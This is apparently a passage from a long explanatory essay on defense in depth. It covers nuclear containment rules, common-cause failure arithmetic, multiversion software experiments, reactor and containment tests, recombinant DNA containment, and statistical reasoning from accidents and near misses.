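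The view a regulator takes also affects how good the containment must be. The committee cited a 1990 NRC study as showing that if core damage occurred no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, the containment could fail in half of all such accidents and the plant would still generally meet the NRC's goal for prompt deaths. A structuralist who wants a balance between prevention and mitigation would consider that containment very weak. Another criterion, which the NRC found in its historical review, would allow the containment to fail in fewer than 1 in 100 severe core-damage accidents.

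The structuralist view does not indicate when to stop adding layers, and its proponents conceded that it had led to excessive burdens in some cases. It had also failed to reveal some important accidents. One is a break that lets high-pressure reactor water into low-pressure pipework outside the containment building, so that the water bypasses the building. Analysts identified it only when they began to model the plant as a whole.

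The weakness of the rationalist view is that the uncertainty in a calculation covers only what the analysts thought of. In the committee's own example, models of fires in nuclear plants estimated the damage to cables but left out smoke, so the committee suggested requiring barriers against it. But the committee already knew about this omission, and a calculation cannot show how many layers a plant needs against omissions that nobody has noticed.

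The paper proposed a compromise, with structuralist rules for the main lines of defence and rationalist rules for the details beneath them. It predicted that the rationalist view would eventually provide the stronger foundation, once risk models could handle most of what happens in an accident. Only the structuralist view can justify a barrier without an estimate of how often accidents will happen, so it is more useful for a technology that nobody can yet model well.

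### The arithmetic of redundancy

On both views, redundancy makes failures rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose a cooling system fails 1 time in 100. If a second system is equally reliable and fails independently, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. With a third such system, all three fail together 1 time in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures are common-cause failures that disable all the systems at once, as when one technician makes the same mistake on each. The usual way to calculate the result is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming, an American reactor engineer, proposed in the 1970s. For two systems,

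P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

where Q is the probability that one system fails and β is the share of its failures that come from a shared cause. The first term covers shared failures and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The systems fail together about 1 time in 925, or more than ten times as often as independent ones.

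For three systems, the exponent in the second term becomes 3, but the first term stays the same:

| Identical or similar systems | All failures independent | 10% of failures shared | 1% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 5,050 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 9,900 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third system to two reduces the probability of total failure by only about 7%. Keeping two systems and reducing the share of shared failures to 1% is far more effective, making total failure five times rarer.

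The model deliberately simplifies by assuming that a shared cause disables every system. It therefore undervalues a third system when a cause would disable only two, and engineers have since developed versions that allow for this. Estimating β is harder. Analysts usually rely on records of past failures in similar equipment. If 20 out of 200 recorded pump failures had a shared cause, β is about 0.1. A new kind of equipment has no such record, and an engineer who assumes independence has in effect set β to zero without evidence.

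### Twenty-seven programs

The problem is especially clear in software, because copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs. In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists proposed having several teams each write their own program from the same specification, then using the output most of the programs agreed on. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes, so the majority would nearly always be right.

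John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

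Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those made no errors. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 130 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for these programs with great statistical confidence.

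Part of the explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out the consequences in a 1985 paper. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Then, for two programs written separately,

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that each program fails on a tenth of those, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program fails on one input in 1,000. Both fail together on one in 10,000, although independence would predict one in a million.

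Supporters of multiple versions objected that the programmers were students and that a professional project would have used stricter methods. Knight and Leveson replied that they had tested the assumption of independence, not every way of writing software. Their reply is sound, because one counterexample is enough to show that separate teams don't guarantee independent failures, although it can't show how often failures will coincide elsewhere. Extra versions still had some value in the experiment, since voting removed many errors. But the result put the burden of proving independence on anyone who multiplies failure rates together, including developers who stack AI safeguards built on similar models.

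### Can redundancy make a system less safe?

Shared failures limit the benefit of redundancy. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that extra safeguards can also do harm. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents with American nuclear weapons, he described how the air force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If commanders lost contact with the radar, the bomber's crew could report whether the base had been attacked. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the radar with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Had it hit the base, commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, which would have looked like an attack.

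Sagan described three ways redundancy can make a system less safe in a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. An added component can damage the rest of the system. People may neglect a task when they think somebody else is doing it, as when two inspectors each rely on the other's check. And operators may take greater risks because they have a backup. NASA managers kept launching space shuttles despite seal damage in the booster rockets, partly because each joint had a second seal. On a cold morning in 1986, the rubber stiffened, hot gas burned past both seals in one joint, and *Challenger* broke apart.

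The ship with four engines shows how the first mechanism works. Suppose that each engine has a 1-in-100 chance of stopping during a voyage and a 1-in-10,000 chance of exploding and disabling all the others. With one engine, the ship loses power about 1 time in 100. With two engines, it loses power about 3 times in 10,000: 1 time because both engines stop and 2 times because one of them explodes. A third engine leaves the figure almost unchanged, and a fourth raises it to about 4 in 10,000. So redundancy is well worth adding up to a point, after which each addition needs its own justification.

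John Downer, a sociologist of technology, raised a different objection in *When Failure Is an Option* (2009). He argued that engineers use redundancy to prove reliability as well as to achieve it, and that this proof is much weaker than it looks. Nobody can test a system for a billion hours, which would take one test rig about 114,000 years. But engineers can test three systems that each fail once in 1,000 one-hour flights, and if the failures are independent, all three fail on the same flight only once in a billion. That figure holds only if fewer than one in a million of each system's failures are shared. Engineers would have to observe millions of failures to confirm this directly, so they can't test this claim in practice either.

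Airliners have an excellent safety record, which Downer attributed largely to decades of flying designs that change slowly and to careful study of crashes. The builders of a new technology can copy the duplicate systems, but they lack that experience. For them, redundancy is a good precaution against the failure of a part, but it can't support a claim that the whole system will fail only once in a billion hours.

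### Diversity, separation and passive barriers

Engineers have three main replies to these objections, all of which try to reduce what the safeguards have in common. The first is diversity. Drouin, in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, gives the example of one pump with an electric motor and another that runs on steam. A power cut stops only the electric one. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that two programs that use different methods can, in theory, fail together even less often than if their failures were independent, provided each is strong where the other is weak. But a designer has to show that the weaknesses differ, and a plant with two kinds of pump needs two sets of spare parts and staff who can maintain both.

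The second reply is physical separation. Drouin's example is a set of pumps with separate pipes in separate compartments, so that a fire or flood in one compartment leaves the others working. After the Sioux City crash, the DC-10's manufacturer added valves that would keep some fluid in one hydraulic system if debris cut the lines in the tail. Separation is easier to check than a calculated probability, because an inspector can use a drawing and a tape measure. It doesn't help when the separated pumps share a design flaw.

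The third is to use passive barriers, which remove some shared causes of failure. Two electric pumps may share a power supply, control software and operators, none of which a concrete wall needs. A passive barrier is also less exposed to Sagan's second mechanism, because it doesn't need anyone to act during the accident. The Westinghouse AP1000 reactor, for example, has a large tank of water above its steel containment. In an accident, valves open and the water drains by gravity over the steel, carrying heat away as it evaporates. The tank is designed to last three days before anyone has to refill it.

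This arrangement still needs the valves to open, and other passive systems can fail with every part intact if the water doesn't move as the designer expected. A pump can force water past a pocket of gas or through a partly blocked pipe, but natural circulation depends on the small difference in weight between hot and cold water, so the same obstruction might slow it badly or stop it. Counting broken components gives no estimate of how often this will happen, and duplicating the system may not help, since a mistake about the physics would affect both copies.

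Failures in passive barriers can also go unnoticed, since a wall with an internal crack looks much like a sound one. As with the latent failures that worry the FAA, the remedy is to inspect the barrier often enough that it can't stay broken for long. Inspection can show that a barrier is in good condition, but not that it will survive the heat, pressure and debris of an accident.

Under the NRC's newer licensing rules, known as Part 53, an applicant must demonstrate that each required design feature does its job. *Design requirements*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), allows the evidence to come from analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of them. The evidence must account for how different parts of the plant affect one another.

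## Tests and experiments on barriers

Engineers cannot repeatedly melt down nuclear power stations to test safety barriers the way they crash cars to test seat belts. They instead test barriers against rare accidents using scale models, separate components, or a less dangerous substitute for the hazard. A barrier that passes may still fail under conditions different from those chosen for the test.

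### The semiscale tests

After Ergen's task force found that a containment might not survive a meltdown, the AEC relied on emergency cooling to prevent one. Emergency cooling injects water into the reactor when a pipe breaks and the normal cooling water escapes. Utilities were already building dozens of large reactors that depended on it, although engineers had little experimental evidence that it would work.

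In November and December 1970, researchers at the AEC's site in Idaho ran four "semiscale" tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor. They heated the model electrically, let the cooling water escape through a simulated pipe break, and then injected emergency water. According to Walker, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core because high-pressure steam in the vessel blocked its path.

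The model differed from a real reactor in ways that probably made the result worse. It had only one cooling loop, while commercial reactors have two to four, which give the water other routes to the core. Small models also have more wall area per litre of water. A vessel shrunk to a sixteenth of its size in every direction has sixteen times as much, because its surface shrinks 256 times and its volume 4,096 times. Hot walls boil the incoming water, so a small model can exaggerate the amount of steam obstructing the flow.

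But the researchers hadn't expected this result even from the small model. Even a poor copy of a reactor can fairly test the calculations, because a method that works for a power station ought to work for a simpler apparatus too. One scientist who worked on the tests said he was fairly sure that emergency water could flood a real core, but that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

Tests at Oak Ridge cast doubt on the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Hot cladding swells and can block the flow of water between the tubes. Industry experiments had found swelling of no more than 60%, but the Oak Ridge researchers found that it might exceed 100%. Hot cladding also reacts with steam and becomes brittle, and can then shatter and leave the fuel in a heap that water can't get through. Reactor manufacturers claimed that the cladding would withstand temperatures up to 2,700°F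 (1,480°C). At Oak Ridge, it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F (1,370°C), or after thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F (1,070°C).

### From test results to a temperature limit

The AEC received the semiscale test results while utilities were pressing it to issue licences faster, and it tried to keep the results quiet. It told its congressional oversight committee about the problem only after two members had heard of it on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page in May 1971.

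In June, before its own task force had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. After a large pipe break, the cladding had to stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) and cool down before it became brittle, and no more than 1% of it could react with water or steam. Manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the reactor was still losing pressure, a quarter to a third of the supply, went straight out of the break. Some plants could comply only by running at lower power, with estimated cuts of 2% at Indian Point II and 7 or 8% at two reactors in Florida.

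This was a sensible way to use a doubtful experiment. The AEC made the plants allow for a large loss of water, so it didn't need to know how closely a real reactor would resemble the nine-inch core. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had recently turned to nuclear power, called the 2,300°F limit too high and the computer programs used to check it "highly inadequate". William Cottrell, who directed Oak Ridge's nuclear safety programme, privately told the AEC that his staff doubted the limit would always prevent brittleness. In December 1971 the board considering Indian Point II's operating licence said it lacked the information to grant one.

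The AEC then held hearings on a single rule for all plants. The hearings began in early 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to *Seventies*, a history of reactor safety in that decade. The AEC adopted the final rule at the end of 1973. It lowered the limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C), allowed oxidation to penetrate no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness, and prescribed cautious assumptions for the calculations. Utilities still had to treat the water injected early on as lost, and once a calculation showed part of a fuel rod drying out, they could not assume that water would wet it again until the reactor had finished losing its pressure.

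Owners have to show by calculation that their plants meet this limit, and regulators needed a more realistic experiment to check the calculations.

### Breaking a pipe on purpose

The AEC had been planning such an experiment since 1963. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, or LOFT, was a small working reactor in Idaho in which engineers could simulate a broken pipe. The AEC originally planned to let the core melt and observe the results. After the Ergen report, it redesigned LOFT to test emergency cooling, but weak management, stricter quality standards and tight budgets delayed the project. Walker recounts that federal budget officials asked why safety research should cost more when the AEC was already licensing reactors it had judged safe.

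LOFT could produce 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth of the output of a large commercial reactor. Modro, Aksan and colleagues (1989), in *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments*, explain that its designers kept the volumes of the vessel and pipes roughly in proportion to its power so that tests would reproduce the events of a real accident in the same order and under similar conditions. The fuel rods were the commercial type but less than half the usual length.

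The first nuclear test took place in December 1978, at half power. The cladding heated up at first, as predicted. After about five and a half seconds, the whole core unexpectedly cooled, several seconds before any emergency water arrived. The temperature peaked at 516°C. In the second test, with the fuel producing as much heat per metre as in a commercial plant, it peaked at 641°C. Both peaks were far below the legal limit of 1,204°C.

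The pumps caused the early cooling. When the water at the break began to boil, less of it could escape, but the pumps kept pushing water into the vessel. For a few seconds more water entered than left, and the surplus rose through the core. In 1982 the engineers prevented this by switching off the pumps within a second of the break and disconnecting the flywheels that would have kept them turning. The cladding then reached 804°C, but the emergency water still cooled the whole core within 65 seconds. Across the large-break tests, only a small part of the emergency water bypassed the core, so the most alarming result of 1970 did not recur in a more realistic model.

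One objection was that the temperature sensors had caused the low temperatures. Engineers had attached them to the outside of the fuel rods, where they could act as cooling fins. Further experiments confirmed that the early cooling was real, but also showed that the sensors lowered the peak temperature. According to Modro and colleagues, the size of the correction was still unsettled in 1989.

*Summary of LOCE L2-2/L2-3 analysis and LOFT/zion prototypic study* compared LOFT with Zion, a commercial plant in Illinois, to check whether LOFT was a good enough copy of a full-size plant. *Analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* concluded that the early cooling was likely in a large reactor too, and that safety calculations were therefore more cautious than previously thought.

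But this conclusion depended on more calculation, and the computer programs had failed to predict the early cooling in either of the first two tests. Those errors were in the safe direction, but the programs might err in the unsafe direction for a different accident. LOFT helped the analysts find such errors. After the second test, they replaced one of the heat-transfer formulas, and the predicted peak temperature came much closer, only about 70°C too high.

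Correcting the programs was more valuable than adding to the count of successes. A short run of successes, like a clean accident record, is weak evidence of reliability. Six successes in six tests rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 40%. A few tests can support a claim of high reliability only if they confirm an explanation of how the system works that engineers can apply to untested cases.

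In 1988 the NRC relaxed the rule, letting utilities replace the prescribed assumptions with realistic calculations if they estimated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The temperature limit stayed at 2,200°F. Later research suggested tightening the 17% oxidation limit. The original tests had used new cladding, but researchers found that cladding absorbs hydrogen over years in a reactor and can become brittle before oxidation reaches 17%.

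### The accident that nobody chose to test

LOFT's designers chose the sudden break of a main pipe because they considered it the most severe test of emergency cooling. Three months after LOFT's first nuclear test, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began with a much smaller leak. Emergency cooling started, but the operators misread the reactor's state and reduced the flow. LOFT then expanded its programme to include small leaks and other faults.

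A barrier that survives the worst case is sure to survive milder ones only if they are milder in every respect. A large pipe break drains a reactor's coolant faster than a small one, but a small one gives operators more time to make mistakes. The same problem arises when developers test an AI system's safeguards only against the attacks they have thought of.

Engineers can reduce this problem by testing a range of cases and asking people who didn't design the barrier to choose some of them. But they still can't learn from a test how often each case will arise in practice. LOFT's operators broke the pipe themselves, so their results didn't show how often pipes break.

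### Pressurising containments until they fail

After Three Mile Island, the NRC wanted to know how much more pressure a containment could take than it was designed for. It sponsored tests at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, where engineers built large models of containments and pumped in gas until the models failed.

Pressure is easier to study on a small scale than emergency cooling. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress around the wall is

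stress = p × r / t

where p is the internal pressure, r is the radius and t is the thickness of the wall. If the radius and the thickness shrink by the same factor, a given pressure produces the same stress. The model that Ludwigsen, Luk and Hessheimer, in *Predictability of steel containment response near failure*, describe was a tenth of full size, but its steel shell was a quarter of full thickness. The wall was therefore two and a half times too thick for its radius, and the engineers had to scale the design pressure up by the same factor.

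The largest model represented a Japanese containment made of prestressed concrete, in which tight steel cables squeeze the wall together. It was 70 feet high and took three years to build, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia to pressurize scale model of nuclear reactor containment vessel*. The main results, with the design pressure scaled where necessary, were:

| Model | Year of test | Multiple of design pressure | What happened |
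|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1:8 scale | 1984 | About 4.9 | The vessel burst |
| Reinforced concrete, 1:6 scale | 1987 | About 3.1 | The steel liner tore and gas leaked out |
| Steel, 1:10 scale with a 1:4 shell | 1996 | About 6 | The shell tore near the equipment hatch |
| Prestressed concrete, 1:4 scale | 2000 | About 2.5 to 3.3 | A leak began and grew until the pumps couldn't keep up |
| The same model, resealed and nearly filled with water | 2001 | About 3.6 | The cables snapped and the wall burst |

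Sandia's engineers counted a containment as failed when it could no longer prevent significant leakage, even if it was still standing. Parks, one of the engineers, calls this functional failure. It is the right test for a building meant to hold in radioactive gas. However, a tear can release pressure slowly and prevent the whole building from bursting, which would release everything at once.

The concrete models leaked at weak points long before the walls gave way. When the gas test on the quarter-scale model ended, the middle of its wall had stretched by only about 0.4%. The liners tore where the steel was stiffer or had been harder to weld, such as near openings. In an overview of this research, Sandia National Laboratories (2006) put ultimate capacity at roughly two to five times design pressure. The NRC stressed in the foreword that the margin at any one plant depends heavily on construction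 details.

Scale matters more for these details than for the wall as a whole. A quarter-scale liner is only a quarter as thick, which makes it harder to weld, so the model may have leaked sooner than a real building would. But a real building has more joints and may have corroded for decades. Sandia therefore tested some parts separately, including airlocks, seals and the fittings that carry electrical cables through the wall.

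The engineers made their predictions before the tests, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Clauss reports in *Round-robin analysis of the behavior of a 1:6-scale reinforced concrete containment model* that the engineers recorded more than 1,000 channels of data at 37 pressure levels. These measurements showed where an analysis went wrong, as well as whether it got the final pressure right.

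All the tests in the table raised the pressure slowly, without the heat of an accident. A building that can hold three times its design pressure could still fail in a meltdown if hot steam softened its seals, hydrogen exploded or molten fuel eroded the floor. The Sandia tests therefore resolved only part of the question Ergen's task force had raised.

In its foreword to the overview, the NRC concluded that existing methods of design and construction gave a margin of safety, and it did not require stronger buildings in response. It expected the results to improve probabilistic risk assessments. Those assessments require both the pressure at which each containment would fail and the frequency of such pressures, but the frequency has to come from other sources.

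### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and inserting it into the DNA of another. They usually put it into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to insert DNA into *E. coli* from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Other scientists worried that such bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Nobody had fallen ill from them, and scientists did not know how to calculate the risk.

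In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most of them agreed that the work could resume with containment matched to each experiment's estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines. The guidelines bound only the laboratories that NIH funded, so a private company could legally ignore them.

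The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Level EK1 used the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, K-12, which already survived poorly in the gut. For EK2, scientists had to show that no more than one in 100 million of the bacteria would preserve the inserted DNA in laboratory conditions designed to resemble the natural environment. For EK3, tests in animals and other natural settings had to confirm the result.

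NIH based the containment levels on conjectures about danger. DNA from primates needed stricter containment than DNA from cold-blooded animals, because NIH thought primate DNA was more likely to carry a virus that could infect people. A laboratory could sometimes use weaker physical containment if its bacteria were less able to survive outside the laboratory. For DNA from animal viruses, it could use P4 containment with EK2 bacteria, or P3 with EK3. The AEC had similarly allowed reactors closer to towns if they had containment buildings. NIH also banned some experiments, including any with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

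Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, designed an experiment to test whether bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect animals with that virus. They chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily and leaves antibodies that are simple to detect. Their team inserted the virus's complete DNA into weakened *E. coli*, fed the bacteria to mice or injected them, and checked whether the mice became infected. The guidelines required them to do this in a P4 laboratory.

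The team published its results in 1979. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the polyoma DNA infected none of the mice. The team did cause infections by injecting mice with material from a bacterial virus that carried two copies of the DNA joined end to end, but this material was far less infectious than polyoma itself.

Supporters of looser rules argued that this experiment was close to a worst case. They reasoned that if bacteria carrying an entire, highly infectious virus couldn't infect the animal it normally attacks, bacteria carrying a fragment of some other virus were unlikely to infect anything. Critics pointed to the infections from the double copy, and added that infection was only one possible harm, since a bacterium in the gut might produce a hormone or a toxin.

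The experiment was a strong test of the danger it addressed, because Rowe and Martin had chosen a virus that would have made an infection easy to see. It also avoided the reactor tests' problem of scale, because the bacterium was the same size as one that might escape and a laboratory could expose many mice. But the critics were right that the experiment couldn't rule out every danger. The remaining doubt was whether results from one virus, in mice, would hold for other DNA and for people.

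NIH had already begun to relax its guidelines when the results of the polyoma experiment appeared. In 1980 it went further and allowed most experiments with K-12 at the lowest level of physical containment. The experiment was only part of the reason. British volunteers had swallowed K-12 and cleared it from their bodies within about a week. Biologists had also discovered in 1977 that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't process, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to do anything in a bacterium.

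In 1959, Philip Sporn warned that any reactor standard would be hard to change later. The rules for recombinant DNA did not prove hard to change, because NIH had issued them as guidelines that it could revise without new legislation. NIH had also divided the work into categories, so it could relax the rules for one kind of experiment at a time. It kept strict containment for work with dangerous pathogens, which had infected laboratory workers many times before.

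## Accident records and near misses

Unlike NIH, which has a long record of laboratory infections, reactor regulators have mostly had to reason from years in which nothing went wrong. Statisticians interpret such records with a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has never occurred in n trials, the record rules out only rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 appears because the chance of seeing no events at that rate is e^(−3), or about 5%.

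A record of 1,000 reactor-years without an accident can't exclude a rate of three accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. Showing that the rate is below one per 100,000 reactor-years would take about 300,000 accident-free reactor-years. The world's roughly 440 power reactors would need almost 700 years to build up that record.

A single accident gives a regulator less information about the accident rate than people tend to expect. After one accident in n reactor-years, the natural estimate is 1/n, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.05/n to 4.7/n. The accident barely changes the upper limit, which was 3/n before, but it raises the lower limit from zero. For a fleet with 500 reactor-years of operation, the lower limit is now about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is hard to reconcile with a claimed rate of one in a million.

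### How an accident becomes a rule

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 melted about half the fuel in one reactor. The hot zirconium cladding produced hydrogen, which burned inside the containment. In *Containment of a reactor meltdown*, Beyea and von Hippel (1982) put the rise in pressure at about two atmospheres. The containment held, but they pointed out that some other American containments would not have.

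The NRC responded with the hydrogen rule. According to the NRC history, this was the agency's first significant rule for limiting the harm from a severe accident. What an owner had to do depended on the type of containment:

| Containment | How it handles steam | Hydrogen control |
|---|---|---|
| Mark I and Mark II (boiling-water reactors) | Small; a pool of water condenses the steam | Fill the building with nitrogen |
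| Mark III (boiling-water reactors) | Larger, also with a pool | Igniters |
| Ice condenser (some pressurised-water reactors) | Compartments of ice condense the steam | Igniters |
| Large dry (most pressurised-water reactors) | The building is big enough to hold it | None |

Filling a building with nitrogen, which engineers call inerting, removes the oxygen that hydrogen needs to burn. Igniters burn the hydrogen a little at a time, before enough collects to damage the walls. A large dry containment has enough volume to dilute it.

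The rule exempted large dry containments, the type of building in which hydrogen had burned at Three Mile Island, and applied to types in which it hadn't. This was reasonable because a single accident, though poor evidence of how often accidents happen, can be excellent evidence of what happens in them. Three Mile Island had shown how much hydrogen a damaged core can produce, and engineers could calculate what the same amount would do in a smaller or weaker building.

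The Three Mile Island meltdown also made it easier to act on officials' existing doubts. In 1972 Steven Hanauer, a senior member of the AEC's staff, recommended discouraging containments that depend on pools or ice. Joseph Hendrie, a deputy director who was chairman of the NRC by the time of the meltdown, found the idea attractive but replied that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power".

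The hydrogen rule had a gap because igniters need electricity and would not work if a plant lost all its alternating current. Hydrogen could then build up and explode when the power came back. The NRC considered backup power for the igniters in Mark III plants but reached no general conclusion and asked each owner to study the problem.

Aviation regulators also turned to nitrogen after an accident. In July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded shortly after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre wing tank. They could not establish the source of the spark, but thought a short circuit most likely. Fuel tanks exploded on other aircraft both before and after Flight 800. Lightning ignited the fuel of a Boeing 707 over Maryland in 1963, the centre tank of a Boeing 737 exploded on the ground in Manila in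 1990, and another 737 exploded at Bangkok in 2001.

The FAA's *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001) required manufacturers to show that nothing inside a fuel tank could ignite the vapour. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) added a second barrier by limiting how flammable the vapour may be. The rule does not prescribe a technology, but the usual choice is a device that feeds nitrogen-rich air into the tank. According to AviationPros' *New Rule Reduces Risk of Fuel Tank Flammability on Passenger Jets* (2008), new aircraft had to comply within two years, and airlines had to retrofit passenger aircraft built after 1991.

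Inerting works regardless of what causes the spark, so the FAA could require it without knowing what had ignited the vapour on Flight 800, but it still had to justify the expense. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews major rules for Congress, recorded that the FAA had estimated the costs of eight alternatives and expected the rule to require spending of at least $136.1 million in at least one year. That figure is a threshold in US law and gives little indication of the total cost.

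Such a rule usually has to prevent only a few accidents to justify its cost. Suppose that inerting costs $1.4 billion and that the regulator values each life at $6 million. A crash that kills 230 people then does about $1.4 billion of harm, so the rule pays for itself if it prevents one. But accidents happen at random, and a rule that prevents one crash on average has a 37% chance of preventing none. The airlines would then have spent the money without preventing a crash, even though adopting the rule was a sensible decision. GAO's *Report Under 5 U.S.C. sect. 801(a)(2)(A) on a Major Rule* cites a similar point from the FAA, that analysts of rare events should look at the distribution of possible results.

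Railway safety rules have also followed accidents. In 2008, Congress required positive train control, which can stop a train automatically, weeks after a collision in California killed 25 people.

### Three accidents compared

The three best-known reactor accidents look like a natural experiment on containment. The table shows how much iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, each accident released into the air. The figure for Three Mile Island comes from the commission President Carter appointed to investigate it, and the other two come from the UN's scientific committee on radiation. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.

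| Accident | Containment | Iodine-131 released (terabecquerels) | Approximate share of the iodine-131 in the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Large dry; it held | About 0.6 | Less than a millionth |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | No full containment | About 1,800,000 | More than half |
| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Three Mark I buildings; they leaked | 100,000 to 500,000 | 2–8% |

The plant with the strong containment building released almost no iodine, the one with small buildings released more, and the one without a full containment released the most. This ranking supports the case for containment, but the accidents also differed in many other ways.

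At Chernobyl, a runaway chain reaction blew the reactor apart, and burning graphite carried fission products high into the air. An American containment building might not have survived the explosion. At Three Mile Island, operators restored cooling before the fuel melted through the vessel, so the containment building never had to withstand molten fuel on its floor. At Fukushima, a tsunami left the operators without normal power for days, and three cores melted.

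Water is another confounding factor. A 1981 NRC study concluded that most of the iodine in such accidents would combine with caesium. The compound dissolves in water, and there was plenty of water at Three Mile Island. The utilities' research institute argued that off-site releases, apart from gases, would be small even if a containment failed, so better containments were unnecessary. A team from the NRC and three national laboratories disagreed. According to Beyea and von Hippel, the team's draft report estimated that 10% to 50% of a core's iodine could escape in some accidents. The Fukushima reactors later released less than that but far more than Three Mile Island, even though the steam from their cores had passed through pools of water.

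The events inside the containment building at Three Mile Island are better evidence for containment than the comparison between plants. Investigators found large amounts of fission products in the building's water and air, and instruments had recorded the pressure when the hydrogen burned. Investigators could therefore tell that the barrier had withstood a real load, although millions of curies of radioactive gas escaped, much of it through pipes that led to another building.

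### The orders after Fukushima

In March 2012 the NRC issued three orders to American plants. One required every plant to keep plans and equipment, including portable pumps and generators, for cooling its fuel after losing all alternating current. Another required reliable water-level gauges in the pools that store used fuel. American officials had feared that one of Fukushima's pools was dry, and nobody could check quickly. The pool had kept its water, but the confusion distracted people during the emergency.

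The third order, issued in 2012, required reliable vents on Mark I and Mark II containments. If pressure builds up in one of these small buildings, operators may need to release gas to keep it from failing, and the operators at Fukushima had struggled to open their vents without power. In 1989, the NRC had urged owners of Mark I plants to install stronger vents, but it had not asked the same of Mark II plants. In 2013, the NRC replaced the 2012 order with a stricter one, which required the vents to work even after the core has melted but did not require filters.

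The NRC also told owners to inspect their plants' defences against floods and earthquakes and to recalculate how severe these hazards could be. Some of these measures had little to do with built barriers. A portable pump, for example, is much closer to a procedure than to a concrete wall, because people have to move it and connect it.

### Scoring a near miss

A regulator who waits for accidents will have very few to learn from, but near misses, which nuclear engineers call precursors, are far more common. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) explains that the nuclear industry was well placed to study them because American plants must by law report failures of safety equipment, the NRC has inspectors at every site, and the penalties for failing to report are severe.

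Analysts score a precursor by estimating how likely it was to become a core-damage accident, given what had already gone wrong. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. If the other generator fails to start 1 time in 20, and the crew then fails to restore power in time 1 time in 50, the score is 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000. The score is the same even if the generator starts, because it measures how much protection the plant had left.

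Sometimes the equipment is broken but nothing happens to put it to the test. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose that a backup pump is out of order for three months, that the plant needs it about once in ten years, and that the remaining protection fails 1 time in 1,000. The chance of core damage during those months is

0.25 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000025

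or 1 in 40,000. A working pump would have made the figure far smaller, so nearly all of this is due to the fault.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* generally counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000,000. It calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000.

The scores can also give a rough accident rate:

accidents per reactor-year ≈ sum of the scores ÷ reactor-years

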